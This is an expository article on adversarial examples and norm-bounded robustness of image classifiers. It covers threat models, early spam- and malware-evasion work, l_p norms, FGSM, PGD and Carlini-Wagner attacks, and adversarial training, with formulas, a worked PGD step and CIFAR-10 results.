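# Norm-bounded robustness of image classifiers and its limits as a model for other domains

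## What adversarial examples are and why they need a definition of allowed change

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. In the best-known cases, someone alters the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier that had labeled the object correctly now mislabels it. Researchers have worked on the problem since at least 2004, at first for spam filters and later, in much greater numbers, for computer vision. Most of the vision work measures robustness against an attacker who may change the pixel values by no more than a fixed amount. That limit is easy to state for pixels, but it is much less clear how to measure the size of a change to an email or a program file.

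### From a picture to a gradient

A colour photograph of a stop sign, 200 by 200 pixels in size, is a list x of 120,000 numbers, three for each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier is a function f that turns x into one label from a fixed set, such as "stop", "yield" or "keep straight". A neural network typically computes a probability for every label and returns the most probable one.

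The loss measures how wrong the model is on a given picture. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. If the correct label is "stop" and the model gives it a probability of 0.95, the loss is about 0.05. If the model gives it only 0.05, the loss is about 3. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce the average loss over a large collection of labelled pictures. It uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss rises or falls when each parameter changes slightly.

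An attacker can use the same calculus the other way round, by holding the parameters fixed and taking the slopes with respect to the pixels. The result, ∇ₓ loss(x, y), where y is the correct label, has one entry for each of the 120,000 numbers in the picture. For a small change δ, which the field calls a perturbation,

loss(x + δ, y) ≈ loss(x, y) + ∇ₓ loss(x, y) · δ.

The attacker changes every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. Each change can be small because the effects add up across the image. This method would be exact for a linear model, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that neural networks are vulnerable mainly because they behave so much like linear models.

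The direction of the change matters far more than its size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) showed this on small pictures of handwritten digits. Perturbations computed for one network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale, reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits barely readable, but accuracy was still 51%.

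### What counts as an adversarial example

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered by a barely visible perturbation. Their attack starts from an image x and a wrong label l chosen by the attacker, and looks for the smallest change r, in Euclidean length, such that the classifier f assigns x + r the label l and every pixel stays within its legal range. Solving this exactly is intractable for a neural network, so they approximated the solution with a standard gradient-based optimiser that minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. For every image they tried, they found an adversarial example that was close to the original and hard to distinguish from it. In one demonstration, they altered a variety of photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, had labelled correctly, so that it labelled all of them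 "ostrich".

Ian Goodfellow, who says he coined the term while helping to write that paper, later argued for a wider meaning. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) does not require an adversarial example to come from a small change, or from any change to an existing picture. Goodfellow counts his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, because he looked for a scene that would confuse the model. He also measures errors against the correct answer rather than human perception, since optical illusions fool people too. Nor does an adversarial example have to fool the model. If it did, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100% and nobody could use it to compare two defences. This wider meaning is more useful outside vision, because it is not obvious what a "barely visible" change to a computer program would be.

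### The threat model

The wide definition is not enough to measure robustness. Measuring it also requires a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge and the changes the attacker may make. A threat model can also cover tampering with the training data, known as poisoning, but adversarial examples concern the inputs to a model that has already been trained.

Attacks can be untargeted or targeted, depending on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, as when a self-driving car fails to recognize a stop sign. A targeted attack requires a particular wrong label. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder who wants to get past a face recognition system into a secure building and must be identified as someone who has access.

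An attacker may know everything about the model or almost nothing. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself, including its architecture and parameters, and can compute the input gradient directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the parameters and has to guess, or query the model and observe its outputs. Researchers use "black box" loosely, and Goodfellow asks them to specify the access they assume, for instance whether the attacker can query the model and whether the outputs include probabilities or only labels.

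Attackers can often fool a model without access to its internals. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) describes an attack in which the attacker sends images to the target model, records the labels it returns, trains a substitute model to imitate it, and computes gradients on the substitute. Adversarial examples for the substitute often fool the target as well, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues had already measured transfer in a harder setting, between two networks of the same design trained on separate halves of a collection of digit images. Digits altered to fool one network produced a 5.9% error rate on the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. This effect was weak, but with somewhat larger perturbations the error rates were 43% and 2.7%.

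The permitted changes are the hardest part of a threat model to get right. If there were no limit, the attacker could paint over a stop sign until it was a yield sign. As Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot point out, a good classifier must call the repainted sign a yield sign, so the attacker has changed the right answer and has not fooled the model. An automatic test would count that answer as an error, because it compares the model's output with the original photograph's label, "stop". The attacker could do the same to every image, so a perfect classifier would score zero.

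The rule must therefore keep the right answer fixed. It should also cover what attackers plausibly do, or the score means little for security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) asks anyone who studies a set of rules in a security context to supply at least one realistic example of it. These two requirements conflict. A very tight limit guarantees that a stop sign remains a stop sign, but it excludes realistic attacks such as a vandal putting a few stickers on the sign. For images, the usual compromise is the norm ball, which allows every picture within a fixed distance of the original.

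### Spam filters came first

Work on evasion began with spam filtering, which *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled as a game. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam email that gets through and loses some amount for each alteration, because an email that no longer sells the product is worth nothing. The filter was naive Bayes, then the standard choice, which adds up a score for the words in a message and compares the total with a threshold. The spammer's best move is the set of edits that brings the total below the threshold with the smallest loss, provided that loss is less than the gain.

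In a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate emails, the filter missed 94 spam emails before any attack. When the spammer could add up to 20 words to each email, the filter missed all 481. When the spammer could only replace up to 20 words with synonyms, it missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the spammer's best strategy, and the misses fell to 93 and 164, respectively. They gave this filter the spammer's exact costs, though they concede that a filter is unlikely to have this information in practice.

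The spammer in that game had perfect knowledge of the original filter too. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and gave the spammer only a test account behind the filter, to which he could send messages and see which ones it blocked. It is an early black-box attack. They defined the cost of a message x by its distance from the email xᵃ that makes the best sales pitch:

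a(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵢ records whether word i is present and aᵢ is the price of changing it. Deleting the product's name, for instance, should cost more than deleting most other words. With every price set to 1, the cost is simply the number of words that the spammer adds or disguises. For filters that add up word scores, they proved that a reasonable number of queries is enough to find a message that passes at no more than twice the lowest possible cost.

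Lowd and Meek tried the method on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of word changes needed was 10 to 12 against one filter and 23 to 34 against the other, depending on the word list the spammer used. The median number of queries, each a test email, ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, although Lowd and Meek expected that a spammer with some knowledge of the field could manage with far fewer. These medians exclude the runs in which the search never started, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

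In both papers, the limit on change represents the attacker's expense. A spammer stops editing when the message would no longer be profitable. The edits can be noticeable, and any reader would find 20 irrelevant words at the end of an email odd.

### Two papers in 2013

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (the date is that of the online copy; the paper came out in 2013), carried the security line of work over to non-linear models. They set out the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability separately, and turned the attack into an optimisation problem. Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". From a malicious sample x⁰ the attacker looks for

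x* = arg min g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

by taking small steps down the gradient of g and moving back to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step leaves it. The distance d depends on the application, and Biggio and colleagues wanted it to reflect the attacker's effort.

The first demonstration turned a handwritten "3" into an image that the classifier took for a "7". The main experiment used malicious PDF files and a detector that counted how often each structural keyword occurred in a file. Removing an embedded object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, whereas adding one is easy, so the attack could increase the counts but not decrease them. With 5 to 10 added keywords, the attack nearly always got past a linear detector. It did almost as well when the attacker knew only the type of model and had to train a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much more robust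 because their score is nearly flat far from the decision boundary, where the gradient gives the attack little guidance. Adding a term to the objective that drew the search towards known legitimate files made the attack more effective against neural networks too.

Szegedy and colleagues, whose paper appeared online late in the same year, wanted to understand what neural networks learn. They limited the size of the perturbation to guarantee that the right answer stayed the same, since a tiny change to a picture cannot change what it shows. The spam researchers had instead used distance to measure the burden that changing a message placed on the spammer. None of the paper's thirteen references is about spam or security.

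Image research then grew quickly and largely on its own. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) complained that many people believed the field had begun in 2014, and pointed to the work of 2004 and a 2007 workshop. The two lines of research still shared much of their mathematics. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of attacks on PDF detectors, lists later work that applied the optimisation approach of Biggio and colleagues to PDF files, program binaries and images.

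### A file that still has to run

Malware detection is a good second example alongside the stop sign. A detector labels a program file malicious or benign. The attacker has a malicious file and wants it labeled benign, and has little use for the opposite error. According to Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, the altered file must still be in a legitimate executable format and must still carry out its malicious logic when it runs. It does not have to look like the original to a person. A file that has doubled in size is still a success for the attacker if it evades the detector and carries out that logic.

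The PDF experiment shows how weakly the size of a change is related to whether the file still works. Biggio and colleagues capped the number of added keywords at values up to 50 to see how fast detection fell as the attacker got more freedom. The cap doesn't help keep the document working. That depends on the rule against removing content, which restricts the kind of change rather than the amount. Their detector was also convenient because anyone can add keywords to a real PDF until the counts match those the optimiser produces. They warned that other ways of turning a file into numbers are hard to reverse, so an attack may produce a list of numbers with no obvious corresponding file.

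Goodfellow described the norm ball as a tool for basic research, and said that for malware the relevant changes would be code transformations that preserve the program's function. Much of the later work on attacks, training methods and proofs of robustness still focused on pixels and distances. The question is how far a definition made for pixels applies to other domains.

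## The norm-ball definition and the assumptions it relies on

A norm expresses the size of a perturbation δ as a single number. Research on adversarial images mostly uses four measures of size, and a change that is small under one can be large under another.

### Measuring a change to three pixels

Take a grey picture of three pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. An attacker brightens the first pixel by 0.3, leaves the second alone and darkens the third by 0.4, so δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4). The size of δ is then:

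- 2 under l_0, which counts the changed coordinates
- 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 under l_1, which adds up the changes
- √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 under l_2, the ordinary Euclidean length
- 0.4 under l_∞, the largest single change (also called the max norm)

For any p of 1 or more, the general formula is

‖δ‖_p = (Σᵢ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the l_p norm approaches l_∞. The l_0 measure, the number of changed entries, is not a norm, because doubling every change leaves the count the same. For colour images, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values changes, so an l_0 distance of 1 in their paper can mean that three coordinates changed.

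### Two search problems and an average

An attacker with a fixed budget ε looks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

maximise loss(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The last condition keeps every pixel value in its legal range. The smallest-change problem instead fixes the outcome and looks for the cheapest way to get there:

minimise ‖δ‖_p, subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

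The 2013 attack by Szegedy and colleagues was a targeted version of the smallest-change problem, with the l_2 norm. If r(x) is the size of the smallest change to the picture x that causes an error, then no attack of budget ε succeeds on x as long as r(x) is larger than ε. Knowing r(x) for every test picture would therefore give the robust accuracy at every budget. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) combines the two problems by having the attacker look for the smallest change that works, but only inside a ball of fixed size.

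Both problems concern a single picture. To score a whole classifier, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, took the usual average loss over the data and replaced the loss on each picture with the worst loss in a set of allowed changes around it. With a norm ball as the allowed set, the result is the robust risk:

R(f) = E [ max loss(x + δ, y) over all valid δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ],

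where E is the average over pictures x and correct labels y drawn from the data. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one. Then R is the share of pictures with at least one misclassified point in their ball, and 1 − R is the robust accuracy. It can never exceed the ordinary accuracy, because the ball includes δ = 0.

Robust risk takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over images, so, as *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* points out, it is not a worst-case guarantee. A classifier with 90% robust accuracy fails on one image in ten, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those.

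### The usual budgets on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates. The usual l_∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move every value up or down by as much as 8.

The l_∞ ball is a box with 2^3072 corners. At a corner, every value has moved by the full 8/255, so the l_2 length of the perturbation is

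√3072 × 8/255 ≈ 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74.

The usual l_2 budget for the same photographs is 0.5, less than a third of that length. Even a random point in the box typically has an l_2 length of about 1.0. But the l_2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the l_∞ limit. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that resists one attacker may fail against the other.

Theoretical papers, such as *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026), often extend results from one norm to another using the inequality ‖δ‖_2 ≤ √d ‖δ‖_∞, where d is the number of coordinates. The proofs remain valid, but the budget can change by a factor of √d, which is about 55 on CIFAR-10. To make budgets comparable, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest setting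 ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel value constant. On CIFAR-10, an l_∞ budget of 8/255 then corresponds to an l_2 budget of 1.74. An l_2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, changes each value by only 2.3/255.

Goodfellow and colleagues justified l_∞ on practical grounds, arguing that a camera that stores 8 bits per value discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to react to smaller changes. This supports a budget of about one step of 1/255, but researchers now routinely use eight. For handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, on the grounds that each pixel is in effect either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. Carlini and Wagner showed that one step can be enough for an attacker. They made Inception v3, a photograph classifier, mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of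 each pixel.

### Why many tiny changes add up

A linear classifier computes a score w·x = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ, where w is a list of weights, and chooses a label according to which side of a threshold the score falls on. A perturbation shifts the score by w·δ, so the attacker wants to make w·δ as large as possible while ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε. (The legal pixel range is left aside here; it can only make the shift smaller.)

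Under l_∞, no term wᵢδᵢ can exceed ε|wᵢ|. The attacker reaches that limit in every term at once by adding ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracting ε wherever it is negative, for a total shift of ε Σᵢ|wᵢ| = ε‖w‖_1. Under l_1, the best plan is to spend the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest weight, which shifts the score by ε‖w‖_∞. Under l_2, the best δ points in the same direction as w, and the shift is ε‖w‖_2. Hölder's inequality covers all these cases:

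w·δ ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The constructions just given reach the bound for p = 1 and p = ∞. For any p in between, *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (2022) gives the perturbation that reaches it, in which δᵢ has the same sign as wᵢ and a size proportional to |wᵢ|^(q/p). The worst shift is therefore exactly ε‖w‖_q, where l_q is the dual norm of l_p.

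Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights, each either 0.01 or −0.01. Then ‖w‖_1 = 30.72, and an l_∞ attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score by 30.72 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96. If each change is still 8/255 in size but has a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.0314 × √3072 ≈ 0.017. The attacker's shift is 55 times that standard deviation, although each pixel value moves by the same amount in both cases. An l_2 attacker with a budget of 0.5 could shift the score by 0.28. An attacker who could change only one value, even from 0 to 1, would shift it by just 0.01.

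For a neural network, the gradient ∇ₓ loss takes the place of w. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, an l_p attack raises the loss by ε‖∇ₓ loss‖_q, and this approximation closely matched their experiments. The fast gradient sign method is a one-step attack that applies the l_∞ case.

Goodfellow and colleagues used the same calculation to predict that vulnerability grows in proportion to the number of pixel values, d. If the average size of a weight stays fixed, doubling d doubles the shift an attacker can cause. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this prediction because designers usually give networks with more inputs smaller starting weights. These weights scale with 1/√d, so the attacker's shift grows like √d. A stop sign photograph with 120,000 pixel values has 39 times as many as a CIFAR-10 picture, but on this account it is only about 6 times as vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel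 and colleagues proved the √d growth for a wide class of networks before training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but weakened and eventually disappeared as they penalised large gradients more heavily.

### How p shapes the perturbation

The choice of p also affects how the change is distributed across the image. For a linear classifier with p = 2, a coordinate with twice the weight of another gets twice the change. At p = 1.5 it gets four times the change, and at p = 1.3 about ten times. The change concentrates on one coordinate as p falls towards 1 and spreads more evenly as p rises.

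Eilers, Duhme and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, looked for this pattern in real networks. They attacked nine image classifiers on four datasets, with p ranging from 1 to 2. For each combination, they set ε so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal value, which made the attacks about equally damaging. They then measured each perturbation's sparsity, meaning how concentrated the change was in a few pixels, and its smoothness, meaning roughly how little blurring altered it.

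Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around p = 1.4. Sparsity mostly fell, as the linear theory predicts, but it also peaked near p = 1.3, and for adversarially trained models that peak was the overall maximum. The best compromise between the two lay between p = 1.3 and p = 1.5, a range that researchers rarely use. Part of the odd behaviour near p = 1 comes from the attack algorithm, since the one used for other values of p doesn't work at exactly 1 and had to be replaced. For most models, the replacement changed more pixels at p = 1 than the original did at p = 1.01. The study is good evidence that l_1 and l_2 are not privileged choices, but weaker evidence about what people notice, because Eilers and colleagues measured the perturbations numerically and did not show them to anyone.

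Even with p and ε fixed, perturbations can look very different. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses an ordinary l_1 budget but also caps the largest single change. Capped attacks could still succeed, with lower peaks and the change spread over more of the image. The l_1 size alone would not distinguish these perturbations from more concentrated ones.

Most papers use p = 2 or p = ∞, which *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) attributes to practical reasons. The linear case shows some of these reasons. Under both norms, the best perturbation and the step that brings a perturbation back inside the ball have simple formulas.

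### What the definition takes for granted

The definition works well on images because six things are true of them, or nearly true:

1. The coordinates are numbers and nearly continuous. A pixel value has 256 levels, which is fine enough for an attacker to search over real numbers and round at the end.
2. The attacker can change each coordinate independently. Moving one pixel value does not force any other to move, and every combination of legal values is still a picture.
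3. Gradients reach the input. The whole path from pixel values to loss is differentiable, or close enough, so the attacker can calculate which way to move each value.
4. Projection onto the allowed set is cheap. Many attacks take a step and then return to the nearest allowed point. Under l_∞, this means cutting each change back to at most ε and each pixel value back to the range from 0 to 1. Under l_2, it means shrinking δ until its length is ε and then dealing with the pixel range.
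5. A small distance implies an unchanged meaning. If x shows a stop sign, then so does every picture in the ball around x, and the original label is the right one for all of them.
6. There is a given starting input. The attacker receives a picture from the data and alters it, and does not make one from scratch.

Black-box attackers can work without gradients, though with more difficulty. The assumption that coordinates can change independently is harder to drop. If changing one number in a file forces changes in others, most points in the ball may not correspond to any working file, and an attack that searches the ball or a proof that covers it will partly concern inputs that cannot exist.

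The score is useful only if nearby pictures mean the same thing, and researchers have always known that this assumption is rough. Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed set to capture perceptual similarity. They used the l_∞ ball as a natural first choice and called for better notions of similarity. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, and declined to say which was best. The definition does not also assume that pictures with the same meaning are near each other. That would be plainly false, since two photographs of the same sign from different angles can differ in almost every pixel.

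### Why it became the benchmark

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* found broadly the same rules in well over fifty defence papers by 2018: the attacker starts with an image from the data, changes it within an l_p limit ε, and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the result. A paper can state this threat model in one line, such as "l_∞, 8/255, CIFAR-10", and anyone can check whether an attack obeys it by subtracting the original image from the altered one and finding the largest difference. Research groups can therefore compare results without coordinating. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly argues that the norm ball is a poor theory of perception but makes the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

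The definition also gave attackers, defenders and people who wanted proofs a shared mathematical object. The attacker searches the ball for the input that maximises the classifier's loss, the defender trains against that input, and a proof has to cover every point in the ball. According to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), this research had clear goals and simple measurements, and automated gradient-based attacks consistently beat attacks devised by hand. The paper describes robustness in the ball as insufficient for robustness in general but still necessary, because a classifier that fails under an invisible change of eight steps per pixel value is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom. It adds that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved.

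Norm-bounded robustness is a toy problem, but it is worth studying because nobody can solve it yet. Treating a score on it as a measure of security can be wrong in two separate ways.

### Two gaps

An attack algorithm tests only part of the ball. The box around a CIFAR-10 image has far more corners than any computer could check, and *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* notes that computing exact robustness within an l_p limit is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) explains that this count gives only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. A weak attack can therefore make any model look robust. For security, a defender needs a lower bound,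 which would show that the model is at least that robust.

Sheatsley and colleagues split well-known attacks into components and recombined these into 576 attacks, 568 of them new, which they ran on seven datasets. The ranking of the attacks changed with the dataset, the threat model and whether the target had been adversarially trained, so testing with only one attack is risky. As a benchmark, they used a hypothetical attacker who always picks the best of the 576. This gives a much tighter bound on robustness than a single attack does, although a better attack could exist outside the collection.

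An attack's failure to find successful perturbations can sometimes be detected from its results. Tighter constraints only remove options from the attacker, so a perfect attack could never succeed more often under them. If a real attack does, it must have missed a successful perturbation under the looser constraints. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* treats any rise in success under a tighter cap as a sign that the search had too little computing time. A certificate avoids this problem for the images it covers, because it proves that no point in the ball changes the prediction.

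The other gap is between the ball and what an attacker can actually do, and no certificate for the ball can close it. Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot made this point in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (2018), while recommending verification as the way out of the arms race between attacks and defences. Even if a defender proves that a max-norm ball of radius ε contains no adversarial examples, an attacker can devise a new way of modifying x that should leave the class unchanged but has a large max norm, and the proof does not apply to it. They thought it infeasible for a defender to anticipate every future attack when choosing which neighbourhood to verify. Even shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is usually a large perturbation under any l_p norm.

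Enlarging the ball, the obvious remedy, soon breaks the assumption that every image inside it means the same thing. Suppose a stop sign and a yield sign differ by no more than 2ε in every pixel value. The image halfway between them then lies in the ε-balls around both, so any label a classifier gives it is wrong for at least one of the signs. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1 and an l_∞ budget of 0.5, the balls around every pair of images overlap, because they all contain the same uniform grey image.

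## Searching the ball and training against what is found

Random search is a poor way to find the most damaging point in a norm ball because random changes mostly cancel out, so most attacks follow the gradient of the loss. Defenders use the same attacks to generate training examples, so the quality of the search affects both how robust a model becomes and how trustworthy its robustness score is.

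### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014, needs only one gradient. The attacker runs the picture x through the network and computes the gradient of the loss for the correct label y with respect to every pixel value. Only the sign of each entry matters: +1 if raising that value would raise the loss, −1 if lowering it would. Every value then moves by the full budget in its own direction:

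x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The attacker then clips any values below 0 or above 1 back to the legal range. The formula omits this step, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, includes it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted attack, in which the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the sign instead of adding it.

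On a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst point in the l_∞ ball. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network isn't linear, so its gradient at x only roughly predicts how the loss changes farther away. The approximation was still good enough to attack the networks of 2014. At the same budget, one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

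### Many small steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones and computes a new gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. One step is

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x^t, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Each stage of the procedure uses one or more of the assumptions behind the norm-ball definition:

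1. Start from a random point in the ball around x. This requires a given picture x, and every point near it must also be a picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point, using the original label y. Gradients must reach the input, and y must still be the right answer at this point.
3. Take the sign of each entry and move each pixel value by α in that direction. The values must be nearly continuous and free to move independently.
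4. Project: cut back any value that has moved more than ε from where it was in x. Projection must be cheap, because it happens at every step.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1. Any combination of legal values must be a legal picture.
6. Go back to stage 2, and stop after a fixed number of steps.

Suppose a pixel value is 248/255 in the original picture, the budget is 8/255, and the step size is 2/255. The ball allows values from 240/255 to 256/255, but the legal range caps them at 255/255. If the random start adds 5/255, the search begins at 253/255.

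- First step: the gradient entry for this value is positive, so the attacker adds 2/255 and reaches 255/255. The total change is 7/255, which is within the budget, and the value is legal. Projection and clipping do nothing.
- Second step: the attacker computes a new gradient, and the entry is positive again. Adding 2/255 gives 257/255, a total change of 9/255. Projection cuts the change to 8/255, which leaves the value at 256/255, and clipping brings it down to 255/255.

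If the second gradient entry had been negative, the value would have gone back to 253/255. This can easily happen because the slope for one pixel value depends on the other 3,071, which have all changed too. FGSM does not check for such reversals.

Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255, which together can move a value by 14/255, enough to reach either edge of the allowed interval from most starting points. Their hardest test used 20 steps.

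PGD could still get stuck at poor local maxima of the loss, so Madry et al. restarted it 100,000 times from random points in the ball around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart in the ball but at almost the same loss, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better points than PGD does. Their evidence came only from the networks they tested, and some later defences make gradients useless to an attacker.

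### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner instead attacked the smallest-change problem, looking for the least δ that makes the network output a chosen label t. The condition "the label is t" is either met or not, so it has no slope to follow. They replaced it with a penalty:

minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ(x + δ) − Z_t(x + δ), 0 ).

D is the l_0, l_2 or l_∞ distance, and Zᵢ is the network's score for label i before the network converts the scores into probabilities. The penalty falls to zero when t has the highest score. The attack fails if c is too small and changes the picture more than necessary if c is too large, so the attacker tries several values and keeps the smallest that works.

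The l_2 version writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w. This removes the need for projection and clipping but still requires continuous values and usable gradients. A count of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the l_0 version runs the l_2 attack repeatedly and, after each run, freezes the pixels that matter least.

The difference between the scores also works well as a loss inside PGD, and many later evaluations use it that way.

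### Training on attacked images

Goodfellow and colleagues also used FGSM as a defence. Half of their training loss came from ordinary digits and half from FGSM examples computed from the network's current parameters. This training reduced the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size still left error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

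Mądry and colleagues put the idea in its general form. The defender looks for the parameters θ that minimise the robust risk:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖_∞ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. For logistic regression, the worst shift in the score is ε‖w‖_1, as for any linear classifier, so the inner problem has an exact solution. With labels y of +1 or −1 and a score w·x + b, adversarial training minimises the average of

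log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖_1 − y(w·x + b))).

A neural network has no such formula, so the defender approximates the maximum with PGD. For each small batch of labelled pictures, training goes as follows:

1. Run PGD on every picture in the batch, against the network as it now stands.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters, using the attacked pictures and the original labels.
3. Move the parameters a short way against that gradient.
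4. Throw the attacked pictures away and take the next batch.

Danskin's theorem shows that the second stage gives the right direction, even though the worst perturbation changes with the parameters, provided the functions are smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly, because these networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in the experiments the loss on attacked images fell steadily.

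The search makes all the assumptions that PGD makes. The training depends most heavily on the assumption that a small change to an image does not change what it shows. Goodfellow and colleagues compared adversarial training to asking a person to label new pictures, except that a rule copies each label from the nearest original. If an attack turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the rule still labels it a cat, and the network learns the wrong label.

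Adversarial training works only if the attack is strong enough and the network large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large budgets, the network learned to classify the narrow set of pictures FGSM produces but had no robustness to PGD. When they trained small networks against PGD, some of the networks gave every picture the same label.

Their CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 were the best of their time.

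| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a normally trained copy | 86.0% |

A defender who had tested this network only with FGSM would have overstated its robustness by more than ten points.

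### What the training costs

Training against a ten-step attack needs ten extra passes through the network for every ordinary one. Each attack pass takes somewhat less compute than a training pass because it needs no gradient for the parameters. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) put the total at about nine times the compute of normal training.

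One-step attacks require much less computation than multi-step attacks, and a random start or added noise can prevent some of the failures that Mądry and colleagues saw. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared such methods with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and is harder than CIFAR-10. At 8/255, FGSM training with added noise reached 22.7% robust accuracy and PGD training reached 23.8%. At 32/255, the noisy FGSM method fell to zero, while PGD training reached 4.1% and a one-step method designed to avoid the collapse reached 3.5%.

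Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with normal training and 87.3% with adversarial training. They explained that a network needs a more complicated decision boundary to keep the whole box around each picture on the right side, rather than just the picture itself.

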